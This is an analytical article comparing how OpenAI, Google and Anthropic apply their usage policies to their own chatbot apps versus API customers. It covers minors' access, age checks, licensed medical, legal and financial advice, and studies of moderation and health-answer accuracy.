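OpenAI relaxed the review in stages. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their apps but no longer had to wait for approval, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register apps. It said it would look for violations with both automated and manual methods. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, on 30 November.

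ChatGPT was the sort of app that had worried the reviewers. It could talk about almost anything, and its users could grow fond of it or ask it for medical and legal advice. If a startup had proposed the same product in 2021, OpenAI would probably have turned it down or asked for strict limits on its topics.

OpenAI had stopped requiring other builders to get approval by the time it launched ChatGPT, so it didn't necessarily break its own rules. It had also said from the beginning that it would support more kinds of apps as it gained experience and its safeguards improved. If this was unfair, it was because outside developers had to work under the earlier restrictions, while OpenAI entered the market as those restrictions ended.

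We know less about what checks ChatGPT had to pass. OpenAI's changelog lists what customers had to submit and when, but has no entry for a review of OpenAI's own app. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account of the launch which says that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise ChatGPT had been released. Staff had guessed that at most 100,000 people would try it in its first week, and a million did within five days. The account suggests that OpenAI had not planned for that many users, but it doesn't prove that there was no safety review, because other safety staff may have taken part.

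In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on uses and content into one policy for "all users of OpenAI's models, tools, and services". The policy's list of disallowed uses did not mention open-ended chatbots. Chatbots had to disclose that they were AI, and products that simulated another person needed either that person's consent or a clear label such as "simulated" or "parody". The dead can't consent, but a label might have been enough for a chatbot like Barbeau's if the chatbot followed the other rules.

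OpenAI divided the policy again in January 2024. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes three lists: one for everybody, one for builders and one for the GPT Store, where people share their GPTs. Builders could not ask end users for sensitive identifiers or act for them without permission, and OpenAI banned GPTs devoted to romantic companionship.

The "universal" policy of October 2025 largely returned to the 2023 arrangement by putting the rules back into one text. The current version still contains rules that only a builder can break, such as the ban on "building or offering" tools that give licensed advice without a professional's involvement. That rule is addressed to "you" rather than to OpenAI, which itself builds and offers ChatGPT.

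## Children and teenagers

A lab can have one usage policy for everyone and still set different age limits for its own app and its customers' apps. Google lets children use its Gemini app but forbids API customers from building apps for anyone under 18. Anthropic bars minors from the Claude app but lets API customers serve them. OpenAI allows teenagers to use both ChatGPT and its customers' apps, though it describes many more protections for ChatGPT than it requires of its customers.

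### Google opens Gemini to children but not the API

Under the Gemini API terms of 23 March 2026, developers must be at least 18. Google also forbids them to use the API in any website or app that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. "Likely to be accessed" is broad wording that clearly rules out a homework app, and perhaps also a quiz game that happens to attract teenagers. The terms contain no exception for developers who check ages or get parents' consent.

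In 2025 Google announced that children under 13 would be able to use Gemini if their parents managed their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control system. Tom's Guide's *Google's Gemini AI will soon be accessible to kids under 13* quotes an email in which Google told the parent of an eight-year-old that the child could use Gemini to "get homework help, and make up stories". A startup can't use the Gemini API to offer that child the same help.

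Google's safeguards rely heavily on parents. Digital Watch's *Gemini AI now accessible to kids via Family Link* reports that parents can monitor their child's use, set time limits and turn Gemini off. Google also promised not to train its models on children's data and to notify parents when a child first uses the app. Gemini has filters meant to block unsuitable material, but Google warned that children "may encounter content you don't want them to see". It asked parents to teach their children to check Gemini's answers, to remember that it isn't human and to avoid sharing sensitive information with it.

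Tom's Guide notes that Gemini becomes available automatically and that parents can then restrict it, so a parent who overlooks Google's messages has in effect agreed to let their child use it.

Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, objected that chatbots could expose young children to risks and pointed to earlier incidents on other companies' platforms. UNICEF has called for strict regulation to protect children's rights. These are arguments against letting young children use any chatbot, whether Gemini or a startup's app, so they aren't reasons for Google to allow Gemini and forbid the startup's app.

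Google gives no reason in its API terms for banning developers from serving minors. Privacy could be part of it. Google uses data from the free version of the API to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it, which is a good reason to keep children's conversations out. But the ban also applies to paying customers, whose prompts Google doesn't use to improve its products.

### Anthropic keeps minors out of Claude but not out of customers' apps

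Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* states that the company restricts its own consumer services to adults. Since 2024, however, Anthropic has let API customers offer products to minors if they add safeguards.

Anthropic suggests that API customers whose products serve children verify ages, filter content, monitor for problems and teach children how to use the product safely. These customers must comply with child privacy laws such as COPPA, the US law on collecting data online from children under 13. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, which it warns is "not infallible". It also says it will audit these customers periodically.

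Anthropic doesn't make it entirely clear how much of this is compulsory. Its usage policy says that products serving minors "must comply" with the guidelines, but the guidelines mostly say what customers "should" do, and Anthropic calls the safeguards "recommendations" when it describes enforcement. Anthropic "may ask" a customer with a high violation rate to adopt them, and may suspend the account if the customer refuses or the violations continue. A customer with few recorded violations could probably operate for some time without an age check.

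Anthropic says it relies on customers because they control the product's design, users and content, and are therefore "best positioned to address risks specific to your deployment". This makes sense for a maths tutor that a school uses in class, since the school knows its pupils' ages.

However, Anthropic also controls the design of the Claude app and decides who may use it. It could build a restricted version for teenagers, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Anthropic's reasoning supports letting customers serve minors but doesn't explain why the company won't do so itself.

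Schools get no general exception. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* let a school give access to its employees but don't provide for access by pupils. A fifteen-year-old who uses Claude legitimately is therefore most likely to do so through another company's app.

Some protections are the same in a lab's own products and in products built on its API. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, monitors its services for abuse, and reports apparent child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Claude doesn't produce photorealistic images or video.

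### What changed at Anthropic in September 2026

In September 2026 a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News was titled "Claude is no longer available for minors". The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog post about users' complaints that week, treated the restriction as new.

heise's *Youth protection* described Claude as an adults-only service and reported that Anthropic would look for "subtle signs" that a user was a minor. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag such users and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5*. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was working with Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI, and would ask some users for an identity document and a live selfie.

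Anthropic also gets users' ages from app stores. Some US states now require the stores to verify ages and share the results with app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude mobile app uses this information to block people under 18, and that the checks are rolling out state by state. The complaints in September may therefore reflect stricter enforcement of an existing rule.

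Anthropic revised its usage policy soon afterwards, effective 12 November. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. API customers can still serve minors under the new policy.

The checks also have drawbacks for adults. Some of the users quoted by The AI Downside said they would cancel their subscriptions rather than show Anthropic an ID.

### OpenAI's protections in ChatGPT and its rules for customers

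OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, or higher where a country's law requires it, and users under 18 need a parent's permission. API customers may also serve minors with parental consent. One version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbids these customers from sending personal information about children under 13 to OpenAI. Under that version, the developer of an app for ten-year-olds would have to remove the children's personal information from each request before sending it.

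OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age. A new prediction can also move an account from the adult version to the safer one, even if its owner gave an adult's date of birth. The account stays open, whereas Anthropic deactivates the accounts of suspected minors, so mistaking an adult for a minor causes more trouble in Claude than in ChatGPT.

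heise had pointed out that teenagers could avoid ChatGPT's protections by lying about their age. Age prediction addresses that weakness, but it helps less with teenagers who don't log in, whom heise also mentioned, because it relies on signals from an account.

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The table compares its main protections with what OpenAI asks of API customers or offers them.

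| Safeguard | In ChatGPT | For API customers | Could a customer build it without OpenAI's account data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out a user's age | Stated age, prediction from account activity, and a selfie or ID check for adults who dispute the result | Parental consent for minors; advice to require accounts | It could buy an ID check. It could predict age only from its own users' activity, and a new app has little of that |
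| Limiting harmful content | Less graphic violence, self-harm content, dangerous challenges, extreme dieting and romantic or violent role-play | A ban on exposing minors to much of the same content; free policies for building filters | Yes |
| Parental settings | Quiet hours, Study Mode, and control over voice, images, memory and model training | No matching rule in the usage policy | Yes, if it creates linked accounts for parents |
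| Warning parents | Notifications about possible self-harm and some other serious risks | No matching rule in the usage policy | Yes, but it needs monitoring and a way to reach the parents |
| Discouraging overuse | More frequent break reminders | No matching rule in the usage policy | Yes, for time spent in its own app |
| Advertising | Currently no ads for teenagers | No matching rule in the usage policy | Yes |

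Only age prediction depends on the kind of account data that OpenAI holds. OpenAI has an advantage there because it has many users with long histories, but so do some of its customers. A messaging company that adds an OpenAI model to an established app could predict its users' ages itself, while a startup launching its first product could not.

The other safeguards mostly take money and staff. OpenAI makes some of them cheaper by offering developers teen safety policies that work with its free content-checking model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) lists six subjects the policies cover: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. The initial release had no separate policy on suicide or self-harm, so a developer would need another filter for those subjects,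 although ChatGPT's protections for teenagers do cover self-harm.

OpenAI's usage policy forbids anyone to use its services to promote unhealthy dieting to minors, shame them about their bodies or engage in sexual or violent role-play with them. OpenAI can cut off customers that break these rules, as it did with the maker of an AI toy. But it only advises customers on safeguards, so they don't have to offer parental controls or warn parents about anything.

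OpenAI doesn't make every ChatGPT feature stricter for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a chart comparing adult and teen settings, eligible American teenagers can connect their Apple Health data and medical records to ChatGPT. This feature is on by default, and a parent can turn it off only if their account is linked to the teenager's.

OpenAI thinks teenagers are better off with access to AI. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares denying them access to asking an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. It also reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure supports the claim that teenagers find ChatGPT useful, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards work.

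### How well ChatGPT for Teens worked in a test

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, runs the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch of the teen version and some after. In October 2026, its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute urged OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe.

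Some protections worked. For example, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play. Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, described others that failed, including those meant to stop ChatGPT from doing children's homework. The institute found that some had become worse in the new version.

The most serious failures concerned warnings to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. In one conversation, a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself. On another account, a tester wrote about needing a plan to end her life, and 30 minutes passed without an alert. Hour-long conversations also produced no alerts.

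Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts across 450 teen safety prompts. Several prompts can belong to one conversation, and some may not warrant an alert, so the count doesn't show how many emergencies ChatGPT missed. But OpenAI advertises notifications for signs of possible self-harm, and a 13-year-old who says she is planning her death is an obvious case for one.

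OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The test was limited because it used new accounts, which gave OpenAI's systems little history to draw on. They might respond differently to a teenager who had used ChatGPT for months. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter protections, but it had advised OpenAI on the company's teen safety policies for developers.

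The accounts in the test were linked to parents, so OpenAI didn't have to guess who was using them, but it still didn't send the warnings. Its advantage in knowing users' ages therefore doesn't guarantee that it supervises them well. The institute didn't run the same conversations through API customers' apps, so the results can't show whether teenagers would be safer there.

### Supervision or protecting a market

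The age rules may differ because labs can verify ages and supervise children in their own apps but can't rely on customers to do the same. If so, labs would probably be more willing to serve minors themselves than to let customers do it, and would make exceptions for customers with good age checks.

Google's rules fit the first prediction. Google knows from Family Link that a user is a child and which parent can supervise. An API customer may know neither. Verifying ages is also difficult. The *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, examined self-declared ages, official records, identity documents and age estimates. It found problems with the accuracy or availability of each, and concluded that none was sufficient on its own.

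But Google's terms don't fit the second prediction, because they apply equally to all customers. A company that sells a tutoring app to schools can get its users' ages from enrolment lists, which are probably more reliable than a guess based on account activity. In the states with the new app store laws, a startup with a mobile app can also receive age information from the store, and Google runs one of the two main stores. Google may therefore tell a startup that a user is fifteen and still forbid the startup to offer Gemini to that user.

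Anthropic's rules don't fit this explanation. The company has account histories, a way to detect likely minors and an agreement with Persona, yet it bars teenagers from Claude and relies on its API customers to protect teenagers who use their products.

The other explanation is that labs want to keep young users for themselves. If so, a lab would bar API customers from serving any age group that its own app serves, and let them serve the others. Google fits this explanation, because it offers Gemini to children and forbids API customers to serve them. Anthropic's rules are also consistent with it, since Anthropic lets customers serve minors and has no app for them itself. OpenAI is the exception, because it promotes ChatGPT to teenagers but also lets customers build for them, and has given those customers free policies for their filters.

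The market explanation also doesn't explain why Anthropic would give up teenage subscribers. A simpler reason may be that each lab has decided where it is willing to take responsibility for children's safety. Anthropic still earns money when a children's app uses Claude, while the app's developer handles most of the protection. Google may be comfortable defending its own safeguards but not those of thousands of outside developers. This accounts for more of the pattern than either of the other explanations, although it could fit almost any set of rules.

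The ban helps Gemini and hurts startups that want to build for children, whatever Google's motive. The current terms took effect after Google announced Gemini for children, but their date doesn't show when or why Google first imposed the ban. Google could review children's apps, as it already may for apps with looser safety settings, and approve those with reliable age checks and parental controls. If it refused even those, concern about supervision would be a much less convincing explanation for the ban.

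## Medical, legal and financial advice

Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API for medical advice, but it sells its own health coach, which can read a user's blood tests. Its rules on children follow a similar pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic do let their customers offer medical, legal or financial advice if a suitable professional takes part. Neither company involves a professional when its own chatbot gives consumers such advice.

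### What app builders may not do

In October 2025 OpenAI banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional had "appropriate involvement", and gave law and medicine as examples. After viral posts described this as a new ban, OpenAI executives said the model's behaviour had not changed, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's note to companies that use AI, also says that people could still ask for such advice.

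The 2025 wording left it unclear who "provides" the advice when ChatGPT answers a question, and one could read it as OpenAI. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has instead banned "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to "others". The ban clearly applies to a startup that offers such a tool, but not to someone who asks ChatGPT about her own health, because she isn't building a tool for others. OpenAI also dropped the two examples and added that nobody may "state or imply" that the AI holds professional credentials.

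The clause depends on what the law reserves for licensed professionals, which varies from place to place. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement". The term could cover a doctor who approves every answer, or one who helps design and test the app but never sees an answer that a patient receives.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians helped it work out what makes a health answer useful or harmful, and gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times. If that counts as the appropriate involvement OpenAI requires when a startup's app gives advice that requires a licence, a startup could meet the rule by hiring doctors to test its app. If it doesn't, ChatGPT would fail the same rule whenever it gave such advice.

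Anthropic's rule is more precise because it lists the kinds of advice that need a qualified reviewer. In medicine, these include diagnosing a condition, changing a medication or its dose, and interpreting test results to diagnose someone or plan their treatment. In law, they include telling someone what to do in a specific legal matter and preparing documents for them to sign or file. In finance, they include recommending particular investments and advising people on their own taxes. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer also remains responsible for the advice.

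Google bars developers from using the Gemini API in clinical practice or "to provide medical advice", even if a doctor checks every answer. Developers also may not use it in any way that a medical device regulator oversees, even if the regulator has approved their app.

The Gemini API terms don't cover direct use of Google's cloud platform, so a hospital that uses Gemini through that platform may have different rules. The terms don't ban legal or financial advice, but Google tells developers not to rely on the API for such advice.

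### What the labs sell

OpenAI began testing a health feature with a small group in January 2026 and started opening it to American users in July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), free and paying users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data. ChatGPT can then compare a new test result with earlier ones and take the user's medications into account. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

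According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users can select a lab result and get an explanation without typing anything. ChatGPT may also send an update when new medical records arrive. OpenAI describes the feature as a support for medical care and says people should not use it for diagnosis or treatment.

Hospitals and clinics can buy a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare. Under OpenAI's service terms, its users may not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG waveforms with it, and they must verify its output and exercise independent professional judgement about each patient. Patients who use ChatGPT, by contrast, do not have to show its answers to a doctor.

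OpenAI's financial products divide in a similar way. In May 2026 it gave American subscribers to its Pro plan a preview of tools that Quartz (2026) described as offering "personalized financial guidance". Users can connect accounts from more than 12,000 institutions, and ChatGPT can analyse their balances, investments and debts but can't move money. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI launches personal finance tools in ChatGPT for Pro users* gives "Am I ready to buy a house in five years?" as an example question. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) announced a version for finance professionals, designed with the banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. OpenAI states in its service terms that its financial plugins and the professional version are for information only and that it doesn't provide financial or investment advice through them.

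A startup using Claude would need a reviewer if it told users which fund to sell, but not if it helped them save for a house, because Anthropic's financial category doesn't include ordinary budgeting.

In January 2026 Anthropic let American subscribers to its Pro and Max plans connect health records and lab results to Claude. Claude can summarise their medical history, explain test results in plain language and prepare questions for an appointment. Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026) quotes Anthropic product lead Amol Avasare, who gave "What does this lab result mean?" as a typical question and promised answers "grounded in their own health history". Anthropic also says it designed Claude to add disclaimers, acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to healthcare professionals for "personalized guidance", although an answer based on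 someone's own medical history is already quite personal.

Google announced in March 2026 that its Gemini-based Fitbit health coach would be able to use medical records. In *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach*, Thng (2026) gives the example of a user asking how to improve their cholesterol. The coach summarises the user's cholesterol tests, points out notable values and trends, and offers "personalized wellness information" based on their medical history. Google tells users to consult a healthcare professional before making changes to their health. According to Google's *A new era for your health and wellness* (2026), the coach became part of the Google Health app in May, with subscriptions from $9.99 a month. *Google Health*, a listing on the US government's Medicare website, advertises the app's access to lab results, medications and allergies.

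### One blood test in six apps

Suppose a woman takes levothyroxine, a hormone tablet for an underactive thyroid. A blood test shows that her thyroid-stimulating hormone is too high. This can mean that her dose is too low or that she has been forgetting her tablets. She uploads the result to an app and asks what it means and whether she should take a higher dose.

| App | Rules that apply | May it explain the result? | Who must review an answer about the dose? |
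|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's terms of use, service terms and usage policy | Yes, and OpenAI advertises this | Nobody |
| Startup's app on an OpenAI model | OpenAI's business terms, service terms and usage policy | Yes, unless the explanation amounts to advice that requires a licence | A licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement", which may not mean reading each answer |
| Claude | Anthropic's usage policy | Yes, and Anthropic advertises this | Unclear from the policy; Anthropic describes no reviewer |
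| Startup's app on Claude | Anthropic's usage policy | Yes, if it doesn't diagnose her or advise on treatment | A qualified person, before she sees it |
| Google's health coach | Google's privacy policy and product disclaimers | Yes, and Google advertises this | Nobody |
| Startup's app on the Gemini API | Google's API terms | Only if the explanation isn't medical advice | No review would make it acceptable |

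As a ChatGPT user, the woman has accepted OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which include the service terms. She may ask both questions. OpenAI encourages her to discuss medical decisions with her doctor, but she can read ChatGPT's answer and change her dose without talking to the doctor.

The startup has a business agreement with OpenAI that lets it offer its app to end users. The app can probably tell her that the result is above the normal range. Telling her to take a higher dose of a prescription drug is much more likely to require a licence, so the startup would need to involve a professional.

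If either app then ordered the higher dose from a pharmacy by itself, OpenAI's separate ban on automating "high-stakes actions" without human review would probably apply. That rule doesn't require the reviewer to have medical training, so the woman's own approval might be enough.

The Claude app is harder to classify. Anthropic's requirements apply to "anyone who uses our products" to make a high-risk recommendation, which includes advice about a dose. Read literally, the requirements would have a qualified person review Claude's answer before the woman saw it. But Claude replies to her directly, so she can't have a doctor read the answer first.

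The rule more naturally reads as covering people and companies that use Claude to advise others. Anthropic tells "users" to set up the review and describes the output as something they deliver to an individual. On that reading, the woman breaks no rule by asking, and the rule does not cover the Claude app. Anthropic instead relies on Claude to recognise that she needs a professional, while a startup that may rely on the same model must also pay someone to check the answer.

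Google's health coach has access to a user's health information, including lab results and medications. Google presents the coach as a wellness service, and a startup building on Google's API could describe its own app the same way. But if Google decided that the app's explanations were medical advice, the startup would have broken the API terms. Under those terms, Google doesn't need anyone's permission to call its own coach a wellness service.

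### Informing someone and advising them

The labs can argue that informing a person who asks is different from selling advice. The woman could look up her result in a book or a search engine, and nobody would require a doctor to approve the page. She also knows that ChatGPT is a general chatbot, whereas a startup that sells a thyroid dosing app encourages her to trust it on thyroid dosing.

Requiring review can also delay help or keep people from getting it. OpenAI executives defended the health feature by pointing out that not everyone has access to care. If the woman must wait three weeks for an appointment, a rule that stopped ChatGPT from explaining her result could leave her with no explanation while she waits.

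Anthropic's exclusions partly support this defence. Its customers don't need a reviewer to give general information about how a condition or treatment works, or to help someone understand a diagnosis or advice that a qualified person has already given. Interpreting a test result counts as high-risk only if the purpose is something like diagnosis, triage or treatment. A startup therefore has almost as much freedom as the Claude app to give a simple explanation. Without a reviewer, its app could explain what thyroid-stimulating hormone is, and probably that the woman's level is high.

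However, the exclusions don't cover everything the labs now offer. General information is not exempt if the app applies it to "the individual's circumstances", and the labs advertise that their health features do this. The exclusion for explaining a doctor's advice also doesn't apply if the app receives blood test results before any doctor has commented on them.

ChatGPT can also explain a result without being asked and send updates unprompted, which weakens the argument that the labs merely answer people who ask. The user chose to connect her records, but a startup's customers would have made the same choice. Charging for apps doesn't easily distinguish startups from the labs either, since Google sells its coach by subscription and Anthropic launched its health connections for paying subscribers.

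The distinction between a general chatbot and a specialised adviser is more persuasive, but OpenAI did not write it into the clause. A startup that built a close copy of ChatGPT would still be offering a tool to others, so it would need to involve a professional if the copy gave tailored advice about a medication dose, however general the rest of the app was.

The same problem arises with legal documents. Particle.news reports that journalists found ChatGPT still drafting them after the October 2025 revision. A startup that used Claude to prepare a document for a customer to file in court would need a qualified person to review it first. Under OpenAI's clause, the startup would have to work out whether preparing it requires a licence.

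The defence therefore justifies letting both labs and startups explain a blood test without a reviewer, but it doesn't justify giving them different rules for recommending a dose, unless ChatGPT is considerably more reliable than a startup's app. Taking too much levothyroxine is equally dangerous for the woman whichever one recommended it.

### How well the labs' own apps answer health questions

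*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the early version of OpenAI's health feature. Clinicians wrote 60 short patient descriptions, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race and sex to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose how urgently each patient needed care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Three physicians independently set the correct answers using clinical guidelines.

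In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone to an emergency department. It also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, a less dangerous mistake.

The figure for emergencies comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and a serious complication of diabetes. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency. The study therefore found a serious weakness in particular cases, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies.

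Adding test results and other measurements raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 55% to 78%, but made its answers worse in one important case. The patient was a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 responses when no test results were given, and in none of the 16 when normal results were included. The blood tests had no bearing on how much danger the patient was in. This is a particular concern because the product encourages people to connect their medical records.

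OpenAI has since changed the feature and the models behind it. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users received, was better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. It also reports that every GPT-5.6 model did better still on its test of difficult health tasks. These are OpenAI's own evaluations, but newer outside evidence also exists.

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok 150 questions about breathing problems through the labs' consumer websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They asked each question twice, in separate conversations. Two respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which app had produced them. The table shows the first-round results.

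| App and model | Clinically acceptable answers | Answers with a major safety error | Too little urgency in high-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (5.5) | 88.0% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash) | 81.3% | 6.0% | 16% |
| Grok (4.1) | 74.0% | 10.0% | 22% |

A third of the questions described emergencies, far more than the apps would normally receive, so everyday error rates are probably lower. For 6% of the questions, ChatGPT's two answers differed enough to change what a patient might do, as did Grok's for about 15%.

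The study didn't include Claude or any startup's app, so it can't show whether professional review makes a startup's answers safer. It also left out questions that depended on missing lab results or needed highly individual prescribing decisions, so the woman's question about her dose might be harder than the ones the apps answered.

The physicians gave no credit for a disclaimer if the advice was unsafe, yet disclaimers are the main protection that the labs' consumer terms offer in place of a reviewer. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the apps should not decide medication changes on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic already require startups to involve a professional in such decisions, while someone who asks ChatGPT has to rely on the model answering cautiously.

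## Whether the same model behaves the same in the app and through the API

A startup that uses an OpenAI model through the API can't rely on it to be as careful about a hormone dose as ChatGPT is. Since October 2025, four research teams have compared labs' apps with their APIs, and all four reported differences. Sometimes the app gave the safer answers, and sometimes the API did.

### Differences the labs create on purpose

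A plain API request normally lacks the system prompt that the lab writes for its own app, so an API customer starts with a less guided model.

Google also lets API customers adjust some of its filters. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and attempts to get around the filters. Customers can set each filter to block most, some or few suspect messages, or turn it off. The filters block messages based on how likely they are to be unsafe, not how much harm they could do, so they may let a serious threat through and stop a mild one.

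For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Google says it leaves them off because the models are already safe enough for most uses. Customers must therefore decide whether their users need more protection. Google's API terms allow it to review apps that use looser settings, but it is unclear which apps it would still review, because the default is already the loosest setting.

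According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, customers can't turn off the protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

Google publishes a filter model called ShieldGemma for developers to use, and Meta publishes one called Llama Guard. Researchers at McGill University tested four chatbots for *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) and report that neither company discloses whether these filters also protect Gemini or Meta AI.

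Apps can also switch models without the user asking. Steel and colleagues used a free ChatGPT account, which gave them the small GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time. Some conversations began on the stronger GPT-5.5 and switched to the smaller model partway through. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues also point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) that researchers cannot test ChatGPT's router for sensitive conversations at scale through the API.

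### Real people in Sora videos

OpenAI's app for Sora, its video generator, allowed some uses that OpenAI blocked for API customers. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explained that people could turn uploaded photos of family and friends into videos after attesting that they had those people's consent. They could also make a "character" from their own face and voice and choose who could use it. The app blocked other depictions of public figures.

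The rules for API customers were stricter. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora*, a guide for developers, said that customers could not generate real people and that the API rejected images containing human faces. Customers could upload characters such as animals, mascots and objects, but had to ask OpenAI's sales team or an account manager whether they were eligible to upload human characters.

The guide gave no reason for the difference, but it may be that the app had its own controls to protect the people shown in videos. People could see every video that used their character, including other users' drafts, and could withdraw permission at any time. Videos made from photos of people carried a watermark when shared. A startup's app would have had no such controls unless the startup built them.

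This is a reasonable argument for stricter rules on characters, but a weaker one for uploaded photos. The app relied partly on users' word that everyone had consented, and a startup could have asked its users for the same promise. A startup using the API could not offer videos of friends and family, though OpenAI could in its own app.

Sora is no longer available through the app or the API. OpenAI published its safety statement on 23 March 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the planned closure the next day, noting how much computing power Sora used. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the end date for the app and 24 September for the API.

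### The "Dual Standards" study

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences that the labs had not announced. The researchers wrote 100 English statements on sensitive subjects, with 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender, and 20 on other subjects such as violence and drugs. They ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to a question about how to kill a national leader.

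During one week in October 2025, the researchers sent each statement to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the app and once through the API. This produced 400 answers, or 200 pairs. They entered the statements into the apps by hand because the websites blocked their automated browser.

GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two members of the team acting together as a third judge compared the answers in each pair. Each judge decided whether the app's answer or the API's was more "moderated", both were equally moderated, or neither was moderated. The term is broad, and the researchers' examples include content warnings as well as withheld information. The team also wanted Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every request to assess moderation.

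The study concludes that the apps consistently moderate more than the APIs. All three judges' counts show more moderation in the apps for both models, but some of the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. A sign test can check this by leaving out the pairs that a judge rated as equal and calculating how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each remaining pair were a fair coin toss.

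The human judges, for example, saw a difference in 10 of the 100 Gemini pairs. They rated the app as more moderated in six and the API in four. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time, and researchers usually look for a probability below 5% before they rule out chance.

| Model | Judge | App more moderated | API more moderated | Both or neither | Probability if only chance were at work |
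|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Humans | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 73 | 0.12 |
| Gemini | Claude | 42 | 6 | 52 | About 1 in 10 million |
| ChatGPT | Humans | 3 | 1 | 96 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 69 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT | Claude | 78 | 5 | 17 | Far below 1 in a trillion |

Only Claude's gaps are clearly beyond chance. The other results don't prove that the app and the API behave the same, because the judges saw too few differences for the test to detect much. The human judges saw a difference in only four ChatGPT pairs, and even if all four had leaned the same way, a split that lopsided would have had a 0.125 probability of arising by chance. Three judges leaning the same way also don't count as three independent confirmations, because they all read the same answers.

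### What Claude may have noticed

The sign test shows that Claude consistently rated the apps' answers as more moderated, but not that Claude was right. Claude gave the same moderation verdict as the humans on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Lipphardt and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between Claude and the humans was 0.04 for ChatGPT and 0.24 for Gemini.

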